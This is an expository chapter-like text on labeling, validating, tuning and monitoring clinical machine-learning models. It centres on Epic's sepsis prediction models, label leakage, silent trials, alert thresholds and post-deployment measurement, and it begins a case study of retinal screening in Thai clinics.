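The human resources team then decided to reject everyone below a fixed score, so that the process would be the same for all. Within months its recruiters were making exceptions. They could be choosy about the management programme in Germany, where the company had a great name, but not about the supply programme in Britain. The recruiters had very likely known this for years, yet their own team had chosen the single threshold. Nobody had withheld anything, but the problem only became obvious once the threshold left some managers short of candidates. Running the previous year's applicants through the tool might have revealed it sooner.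 Other exceptions were harder to justify, such as when a recruiter just wanted to give a chance to someone who had missed by one per cent.

*Hiring algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2024) draws on two years of fieldwork with the developers of a hiring system. The developers originally wanted to leave out domain experts and rely on the data, but in practice they alternated between excluding the experts' knowledge and bringing it back in. Using the system made both groups think about how they reached their conclusions, and they ended up combining machine learning with the experts' judgment. Human resources staff saw the tool as an opportunity, not a threat to their expertise.

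The two kinds of judgment still conflicted. Human assessors turned down candidates whom the tool had scored at 92%, and the one person who got an offer for the sales programme in Spain had a score that would normally have ruled him out. At a meeting in spring 2019, the human resources manager asked whether the tool worked, and the manager of the AI team asked whether the human assessment did. They couldn't answer either question by comparing scores with job offers, because the assessors had decided who got the offers. They would have needed to agree on what makes a good trainee, and the tool's standard was based on the appraisal scores used to identify its top performers.

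## Choosing what the system should predict

Many teams, like the company that used appraisal scores for its hiring tool, choose a label because it is already on file. They want to know whether a patient has sepsis or a child is in danger, but their database records what somebody wrote down, ordered or billed. Practitioners usually know how those entries differ from the real condition. Once a team uses the entries as labels, the model cannot learn that difference, and testing won't reveal it because the test cases are labeled the same way.

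### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Early treatment helps, but doctors often struggle to tell whether a patient has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted a patient as a case if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who evaluated Epic's model, objected to both choices. Hospitals and departments bill differently, and clinicians miss some cases of sepsis. A label based on clinicians' actions includes only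 the cases they noticed, starting from when they noticed them.

This fits badly with Epic's stated purpose for the model, which was to find the harder cases that clinicians might otherwise miss, according to a company statement carried by TechTarget. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis and nobody billed for it, that patient went into the training data as a non-case, which trained the model to give such patients low scores.

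The model also used antibiotics as an input, which made label leakage possible. Training gives weight to anything correlated with the label, including a falling blood pressure or a doctor's reaction to one, so the model could score well by detecting clinicians' suspicion. Some of that suspicion probably came from tacit knowledge, as when a nurse thinks a patient's colour looks wrong and persuades a doctor to order a test. The model could pick up this knowledge, but its predictions would only repeat it to the people who already had it.

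In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well the model predicted sepsis before clinicians acted. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and replaced the billing label with a combination of two official definitions. For each stay they took the model's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated the test with earlier cut-offs. The earliest came before any order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that staff already suspected sepsis.

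| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before that and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The figures in the top row have no clinical use, because they include scores from after the patient had developed sepsis. (*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) wrongly presents an AUROC of 0.87 as meaning that the model found 87% of cases.) The middle row shows the usual test of such a model. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had started to act before the patient met the definition of sepsis, so this row also includes many scores that came too late to inform them. When Kamran and colleagues excluded those scores, the model did no better than guessing.

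Leakage explains only part of the fall, because less data is also available early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis definition. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of Epic's drop may therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting earlier.

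Kamran and colleagues hypothesize that the antibiotics input partly caused the rest. Epic's model did worse when they counted only predictions made before the first diagnostic order (0.49) than when they counted those made before the first treatment order (0.55). The model may have relied on several signs of clinicians' suspicion, not just antibiotics. Diagnostic orders also tend to come earlier, which makes the task harder.

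### How leakage passes the usual checks

The crudest leakage comes from using data that do not exist yet when the prediction is due. Hospitals finalise diagnosis codes for billing only after a patient has left. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone and reached AUROCs of about 0.97. The codes for brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. One model also relied on the code for a superficial injury to the cornea, possibly because staff record such minor things only when a patient is fairly stable. They also reviewed 92 published models that used versions of one public database to predict something within the same hospital stay. Of these, 37 used diagnosis codes as inputs, despite a warning against this in the database's documentation.

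Leakage can also come from the way a team assembles its cases. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes training sets in which the sepsis patients' records stop at the onset of sepsis, while everyone else's run to the end of the stay. Patients often come off a ventilator shortly before discharge, so a model can learn that this event means "no sepsis".

A careful check of dates will catch future data, but it would not have caught the antibiotic orders in Epic's model, because those orders are already on record when the model makes its prediction. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that a builder also has to ask why each piece of data is there. Having had a lactate test means little if the hospital runs one on every new patient, but when a doctor orders one in the middle of the night, the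 order itself is a sign of worry, whatever the result. Clinicians know which tests are routine on their ward, but the database may hold routine and non-routine tests in the same column.

Models can predict a great deal from what clinicians do. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and records of the care team's actions. Without any laboratory results, vital signs or notes, these models performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record. A hospital could reasonably use such a model to plan its beds, even though the doctors already know who is ill, but it would be of little use for warning those doctors.

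### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company adopted a more common definition of sepsis onset, made the model depend less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's scores with three definitions of sepsis at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The researchers trained the model on the Sepsis-3 definition, using about 250,000 past visits. They then ran it for nearly six months without showing its scores to staff, and used the scores from 198,494 visits for the comparison.

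| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Every row uses the same patients and scores. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, which it was not trained on, but a larger share of its alerts were correct under Sepsis-3, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more than twice as many patients as cases. If a hospital compares sepsis products by AUROC, the differences it sees could easily come from the definitions of sepsis used. The hospital also has to decide which of the three definitions, if any, matches the patients its nurses and doctors want to be alerted about, and it can't determine that statistically.

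The second version seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicion. Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test and reported no significant loss of performance before treatment. But under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. A measure based on the precision of the alerts rose at the same time, so excluding later scores had probably also changed the mix of patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found only a small drop at four other health systems, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

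Epic also changed the inputs, the type of model and the training data, so the new label alone does not deserve the credit. The new label also keeps one of the old label's faults. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, their Sepsis-3 label counts only patients who eventually had cultures and antibiotics, so anyone whose sepsis was never treated is still labeled a non-case.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

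Billing data can mislead even when every bill is correct. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients with complex needs for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's health care costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had poorer access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

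Unequal access to health care was well documented, so the fault was hardly due to missing tacit knowledge. The developers could have found it by asking what has to happen before a cost appears in the data. The patient has to get to a clinic, a doctor has to order something, and somebody has to pay for it. Clinic staff could have told them which patients tend to drop out along the way. Some child protection tools predict foster care placement as a stand-in for danger to a child, and placement likewise depends on an official's decision.

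### Labels made by experts

A team that distrusts billing and treatment data can have experts label the cases. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months watching a large US hospital evaluate five radiology tools whose developers had mostly used expert labels. "Ground truth" is the developers' term for the labels they treat as correct. The tools outlined brain tumours, estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, checked mammograms and ultrasound scans for breast cancer, and sorted chest X-rays by urgency. All five came with impressive accuracy figures.

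Most of the managers in charge were radiologists. At first they judged the tools by these figures and by the credentials of whoever had labelled the images. Then they tried the tools on the hospital's own cases, labelled by its own experts, and all five disappointed them. One manager called the brain tumour tool's segmentation "atrocious" and said it took "half the scalp with it".

The managers looked for an explanation by comparing the tools with the way radiologists work. The breast ultrasound tool classified a lump from two regions that a physician had marked on the image. A radiologist would normally compare the ultrasound with the mammogram and, if still unsure, could order an MRI scan or a biopsy. The label "suspicious" records the radiologist's final conclusion. The tool had to reach the same conclusion from only a fraction of that evidence, and it could not order further tests. Lebovitz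 and colleagues describe this as training on experts' "know-what" while leaving out their "know-how", a distinction they trace to Ryle and Polanyi.

This explanation fits the breast tools better than the brain tumour tool, which looks more like a technical failure if it was marking the scalp. The bone age tool may have had another problem. Hospitals use different reference atlases to judge bone age, and one manager wondered whether the developers had worked to a different standard. Local practice also affected the labels in the chest trial, where managers decided to count an enlarged heart as "normal". This changed how many patients the tool would move up the queue.

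Expert labels also contain the experts' mistakes. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research showing that US radiologists miss up to 12% of breast cancers on the first mammogram. Radiologists disagree with one another about bone age, and the same radiologist may read the same X-ray differently on another day. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of training cases, but the model will learn any blind spot the experts share. If the model is then tested against the same labels, correctly finding a cancer that the expert missed counts as an error.

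Later evidence can correct some of this. The hospital's breast trials used biopsy results or a three-month follow-up where they existed. But radiologists send patients for biopsy because something looks suspicious, so biopsies alone reveal little about the cancers nobody suspected. No further test can establish bone age or the edges of a brain tumour, so the team has to work with expert opinion.

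### Testing a proposed label with practitioners

The following steps combine methods from these studies. A team can do most of them before it trains a full model.

1. **Fix the decision and the moment.** Ramadan and colleagues advise setting the time of prediction in advance, then checking with clinicians whether each input is really known by then. If a nurse has to decide at six in the morning whether to call a doctor, notes from the nine o'clock round are no use to her.
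2. **Ask how a case gets the label.** The people to ask are those who make the entries, including billing staff. They should describe cases that get the label without having the condition, and cases that have the condition but never get the label.
3. **Have practitioners judge past cases without seeing the label.** The pile should mix labelled and unlabelled cases. The team writes down the criteria first, and at least two practitioners then judge each case separately, using the whole record apart from the label.
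4. **For an early warning system, repeat this with the record cut off at the moment of prediction.** Yang and colleagues give the example of patients three days after pancreatic surgery. Reviewers see only what was available by 06:00 and decide whether the recovery is off course, without knowing who later had complications. This shows whether there was anything to notice yet.
5. **Go through the mismatches in both directions.** Ten patients whom the practitioners call septic and the label does not are worth discussing one by one, because they may have something in common, such as a ward that rarely takes cultures.
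6. **Score a trial model under each plausible label.** The team should also count only the predictions made before practitioners acted, and look at which patients move on or off the alert list.

Practitioners will disagree about some cases, and the team should find out why before it takes a vote. Sometimes they mean different things by the same word. If one child protection worker takes "at risk" to mean this week and another takes it to mean this year, the team needs two labels. Sometimes one practitioner noticed a line in the notes that the other overlooked, and they will agree once both have read it. They may also agree about a patient's condition but differ on how ill someone must be before they would call a doctor. The team can address that disagreement when it sets the alert threshold, without changing the label.

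Experts will still disagree on some cases. The radiology managers handled this by averaging two readings, using a consensus or relying on one senior colleague. The last option is quick, but it trains or tests the model on one person's habits, which was one of Forsythe's complaints about expert systems. It is better to keep every reader's judgment and report how much they differed. Having the same readers reread some cases a few weeks later will show how consistent each one is. If two radiologists disagree on one case in five, a model that disagrees with each of them equally often may be as good as they are, but these labels can't show whether it is better.

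If practitioners cannot agree even on cases the team expected to be easy, the label is probably too vague to train on. The team can then predict something narrower that everyone recognises, such as a blood value crossing a set limit within the next day, and let the staff interpret it.

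## Testing the system on local cases

A hospital that buys a sepsis model receives accuracy figures from other hospitals, often based on a label its own staff would not have chosen. Local validation gives it figures for its own patients. The hospital first runs the system without showing anyone the results. It counts the alerts, checks how many would have told staff something new, and agrees on a threshold with the people who will respond to them. Before launch, it should also decide what would make it switch the system off, and after launch it keeps measuring.

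### Running the system silently

A test of this kind, called a silent trial, gave the CHARTwatch team in Toronto time to deal with a changed blood test.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. It had an AUROC of 0.90 on images held back from the original dataset, but only 0.50 on new patients in late 2020, when it flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right, so the team gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, which barely helped. Then they noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 on a second group of new patients. Interviewing surgeons would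 not have uncovered this data error.

Hospitals have no agreed method for such trials. According to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, silent trials of models that predict deterioration in hospital patients lasted from two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines. Melissa McCradden, who worked on the kidney study and now leads a project to write guidelines, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

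How long the test should run depends mainly on how many true cases turn up. A small hospital with two sepsis cases a week would collect about 26 in three months, barely enough to tell a sensitivity of 40% from one of 60%. The code that identifies those cases also needs checking. In their silent trial at Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues checked theirs against 35 randomly chosen patient records.

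### Working out the figures

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published the best-known local validation of a sepsis model. They tested the first Epic Sepsis Model on past records rather than in a silent trial, but the arithmetic is the same. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the study covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The rest of the table can be filled in by subtraction.

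| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and caught the other 843, so its sensitivity was 33%. It raised alerts on 6,971 stays, including those 843, so its positive predictive value was 12%. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation gives this number as 15, which does not fit the counts. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own figures, according to the University of Michigan.

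Staff experience alerts by the shift. Averaged over the study's 319 days, and assuming one alert per patient, the model would have flagged about 22 new patients a day across the hospital, or 11 in a twelve-hour shift. Two or three of the 22 would have had sepsis. If clinicians had instead rechecked a patient every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would have made 109 checks for each case they found.

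The model is only useful if it finds patients whom staff would otherwise have treated late. The Michigan team counted treatment as timely if the patient got antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours after. The model flagged 183 patients who did not get antibiotics in time, about four a week, or one for every 38 patients flagged. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed.

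According to these figures, the model flagged about a fifth of the roughly 870 patients whom staff treated late, and about two fifths of those treated in time. It was therefore less likely to flag the patients who most needed an alert, as one would expect if it had partly learned to detect clinicians' suspicion.

### Choosing a threshold with the staff

Epic disputed the study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports the company's response that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. Epic also said that hospitals must tune the model before using it, and that the model would likely have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. In Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), two of its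 clinicians added that the company had built a tool that let every customer test the model on its own patients.

The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model would also have detected fewer than the third of cases it did detect. The AUROC would have stayed the same. Epic was right, though, that the best threshold depends on who has to answer the alerts.

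Staff know how many alerts their team can answer, but this is usually not written down. A charge nurse may know that two people cover the ward after three in the morning, or that nobody will look at a screen during handover. If each check takes ten minutes, 22 flagged patients a day would take nearly four hours of staff time. The hospital can then ask its staff whether finding four more patients a week is worth that time.

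*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department model whose developers set a limit of 15 false alerts a day before they built it. They wanted the model to catch 80% of sepsis patients within that limit. When they tested it on 93,733 later visits, it caught 76.4% and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the patients without sepsis, or about ten false alerts a day.

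Staff can also review individual cases. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues) recommends setting the threshold after a silent trial in which front-line clinicians judge whether the flagged patients were worth reviewing. A nurse who sees a week of silent alerts might point out that half of them are for patients just back from surgery, whose fast heart rates don't worry clinicians. The hospital could then set a different threshold for the nurse's ward.

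### Why results differ between hospitals

Epic's first sepsis model performed better at some hospitals than at others. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught only 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median warning time of zero minutes. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient visits, the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish in patients who are already very sick.

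A meta-analysis of 22 studies put the sepsis model's average AUROC at 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic responded that most of those studies tested its first-generation models.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. It outperformed the first version at every site, but results still varied widely between sites. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

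| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value per prediction, next four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

A hospital cannot rely on another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. The AUROC is also a poor guide to how useful the alerts are. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct than in Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common.

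Much of the variation in AUROC probably comes from which patients are in the data. A man who visits the emergency department with a sprained wrist and goes home is an easy non-case, and a hospital with many such visits will get a high AUROC. Emergency patients who went home accounted for 68% of the visits that Dutta and colleagues studied. The model's AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. When Dutta and colleagues scored each prediction separately, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that wants alerts on its wards should therefore measure the model's performance there.

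The 60% in the table also leaves some patients out. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and if they are counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of the cases there. Doctors can often see that these patients are ill on arrival, so missing them may matter less than it seems. But the figure depends on how fast a hospital draws blood, which its own nurses could estimate.

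### Counting by patient or by prediction

The last two rows of the table show very different results for the same model. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays three days gets almost 300 scores. The researchers can check whether the model ever flagged the patient before she developed sepsis, or they can check whether sepsis followed soon after each score.

Suppose a patient's score is calculated every 15 minutes and stays above the threshold for the 40 hours before sepsis begins. If we count by patient, this is one correct alert. If we count each score as a prediction of sepsis within the next four hours, only the last 16 are correct and the 144 before them are false alarms, so the positive predictive value is 10%. A patient who never develops sepsis can add one false alarm to the count by patient and hundreds to the count by score.

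*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on the same data, from 31,951 stays at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. The second Epic model was running silently at these hospitals without local tuning. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for each true one when evaluated by patient, and an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one when evaluated by prediction.

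Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. Ward staff could not select scores this way, because they would need to know in advance when sepsis will start. The method also ignores any false alerts that septic patients set off before those eight hours. Patients without sepsis had little time to set off false alerts, since half of them left within 4.7 hours, while the median stay with sepsis was 6.8 days.

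Counting by prediction has its own faults, since the result changes with the time limit and a warning that comes a day early counts as wrong. Studies are also hard to compare. Dutta and colleagues counted by prediction too, with an eight-hour limit, and got 0.84. Local training may have helped their model, but Tuttle and colleagues also averaged a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay, which compares patients only with others at the same hour. Alerts and sepsis are both most common soon after arrival, so a model looks better if it gets credit for scoring new arrivals above patients on their third day.

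The count a hospital uses should depend on what it does with the alerts. If it puts patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay, it can count sepsis that develops at any time in that period. Wong and colleagues found that staff would then check between four and eight alerts per case of sepsis. If each alert calls a nurse to the bedside, it makes more sense to count only sepsis that develops within a few hours. With a twelve-hour limit, staff would check between 21 and 35 alerts per case.

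To estimate the workload, a hospital should count only the alerts that would reach someone. Many hospitals silence a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of the rest would still be false. Silencing can also hide a true alert. If a nurse answers a false alarm at two in the morning and the system then stays quiet until ten, it cannot warn her about sepsis that starts at seven. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. A hospital therefore needs to test the silencing rule together with the model.

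### A model that transferred without tuning

Some models work well at new sites without local changes. Duke University trained its sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, on its own patients from 2014 and 2015, and its nurses have used it with emergency patients since 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. They did not retrain it. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, higher than in Duke's original test.

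This is strong evidence against the idea that every site needs its own model, but Summa still needed local validation to know that the model worked there. The test also used past records of emergency patients, who are easier to rank than ward patients, so the AUROCs are not comparable with those from whole hospitals. The department with the highest AUROC had the lowest positive predictive value, 16% at the threshold that caught 60% of its cases.

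The choice of threshold still made a large difference. In the biggest department, the lowest threshold would have meant checking about 47 alerts for each case of sepsis. A higher one cut this to five while catching 84% of cases. But the preprint reports both 7 and 29 alerts a day in that department for settings with the same positive predictive value. Summa would need a silent trial to find out how much work the system would create for its staff.

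### What local tuning repairs

Tuning means adjusting a model's internal numbers to fit a hospital's own past patients. It helps when the inputs relate to the outcome differently at the new site, for example because the patients are older or the nurses record observations less often. Before training, the hospital has to match each input to its own records. Dutta and colleagues tuned Epic's second version and got an AUROC of 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported from the hospitals where it developed the model.

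It is unclear how much of such a result is due to tuning. All four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had tuned the model, so the researchers could not say how it would have performed untuned. At Tufts, the untuned model's AUROC by patient was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the four tuned ones. This gives some reason to doubt that tuning explains most of the second version's improvement, though it does not prove that tuning is useless, because the patients differed.

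Even after local training, the model that Dutta and colleagues tested produced many false alerts. At the threshold that best balanced false alerts against missed cases, it flagged 21% of all visits. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the best threshold was twice as high, yet the model still flagged 36% of them, and four fifths of those alerts were false. No threshold brought the positive predictive value above 50%. Sepsis is uncommon, and many people who don't have it show its early signs.

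Tuning also cannot add what the hospital never records, such as a nurse's impression of a patient's colour. It may even cause the model to miss some local cases. If one ward rarely takes cultures, many of its septic patients will count as non-cases under the Sepsis-3 label, and the tuned model may learn to give such patients low scores. A practitioner who knows that ward could warn the team.

Departments within one hospital can differ as much as hospitals do. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined nine services at one institution and found that lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine. Machine learning models handled these differences better than fixed scoring rules. A single tuned model may therefore be good enough for the whole hospital, but an overall performance score could hide inadequate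 performance in a particular ward.

### Measuring after launch

Once staff act on alerts, the records no longer show what would have happened without them. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would become seriously ill without early treatment. Before launch, its positive predictive value is 30%. After launch, staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent 15 of the 30 illnesses. This halves the measured value to 15%, even though the model is just as good at identifying patients who would become ill without treatment.

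Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, showed this by simulating the use of a published model. Although the model itself did not change, its measured AUROC fell as its alerts led to more treatment and more effective treatment. A hospital that mistook this drop for a decline in the model's quality might retrain or withdraw a model that was saving lives.

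With sepsis, the error can also go the other way and make the model look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and these orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. Some flagged patients will then count as sepsis cases partly because the model flagged them. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They think the effect was small because the four systems recorded about as much sepsis as before and had already been using alerts from the first version.

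A model can even do harm while remaining accurate. If it predicts that a patient will die, and doctors stop treating her because of the prediction, her death makes the prediction correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that this can happen, and that a drop in accuracy after deployment is sometimes a good sign.

Hospitals could avoid the problem by withholding the output for some patients at random and measuring accuracy only on them. This works, but Ansari and colleagues note that it becomes hard to defend once staff rely on the system. They propose estimating how many illnesses the alerts prevented and adding these to the illnesses observed. In the example, 15 prevented illnesses among 100 flagged patients add 15 percentage points to the measured 15%, which restores the original 30%. But the hospital must know how well the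 treatment works for comparable patients, and the method handles only models that make one prediction per patient, so it cannot yet correct the figures for a sepsis model that updates every 15 minutes.

Retraining on records from after launch has the same problem. The Duke team noted in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that Sepsis Watch may prompt treatment for patients who then never develop sepsis. A new model trained on those records could learn to rate such patients as low risk, as the pneumonia model did with asthmatics.

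Hospitals can also measure whether care has improved. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two children's emergency departments where an alert led clinicians to call a short team meeting about the patient. The model did worse than its vendor had reported, yet children with sepsis got their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics perhaps 10 minutes sooner. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, which could have been chance. A hospital that had looked only at accuracy would have missed these gains, although other changes in the departments might explain them, since the study was a before-and-after comparison.

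There is little evidence that the Epic model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found one study suggesting that it might, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. They consider the study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes and because staff who look harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if the alerts save no one.

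### Deciding in advance when to withdraw it

After launch, any disappointing figure can have an innocent explanation, and people who have spent a year on a project will tend to find one. That is a good reason to write down the conditions for withdrawing the system before launch. A fall in AUROC should lead to an investigation, but it is a poor condition for withdrawal on its own because it could mean the system is working.

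Other measures are less ambiguous. A hospital might agree to turn off the alerts if, for two months in a row, they lead staff to fewer than one patient a week whom nobody had already suspected of having sepsis, or if alerts on a shift regularly exceed the number that nurses said they could answer. To record what staff already suspected, the hospital has to ask them a quick question at the time of the alert, since they may not remember later. The hospital can also count the sepsis cases among patients the model never flagged. Ansari and colleagues show that acting on alerts does not distort this count, provided the system influences staff only through its alerts. That condition fails if nurses become less watchful of patients without an alert.

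Somebody also needs the authority to switch the system off, and staff need to know how to look for sepsis without it. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently side by side because the hospitals already depended on them for patient care.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire their models. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of its sepsis model.

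## Fitting the system to the site: retinal screening

Local validation depends on whether the site can supply the inputs the model needs. Google's model for diabetic eye disease classified photographs about as well as specialists. But when nurses in eleven Thai clinics began using it, the model rejected more than a fifth of the photographs they took.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, which early treatment can prevent. A nurse can do the screening by photographing the retina through the pupil with a special camera, as long as someone can interpret the photographs.

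### How nurses screened before

Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* cites a 2017 report that put the actual figure at around 50%.

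Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) describe the screening process in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. A nurse photographed the patient's eyes, checked the photographs and sent them to an eye doctor, usually elsewhere, who decided whether the patient needed an examination. If the photographs looked normal to the nurse, she typically emailed them in a batch covering several weeks, and the results took another week or two. Some nurses were already sorting patients by urgency. If something looked wrong, they used instant messaging and got an answer within days, or occasionally hours. MIT Technology Review reports that the process could take up to ten weeks, which probably applies to the batches.

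Nurses differed in how well they could read the photographs. Most felt able to tell whether a patient had the disease, but not how severe it was. One told the researchers, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." This resembles Polanyi's cases of recognising something without being able to describe it, though training in grading photographs might have taught her the terms.

Google's model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, while the patient was still at the clinic. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) had already compared it with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening programme. But all of these photographs were "gradable", meaning clear enough to classify, so the test could not show how the model would perform on unclear ones.

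### What happened in the eleven clinics

Emma Beede, a researcher at Google, and her colleagues visited the clinics regularly over eight months to watch the nurses work and interview them.

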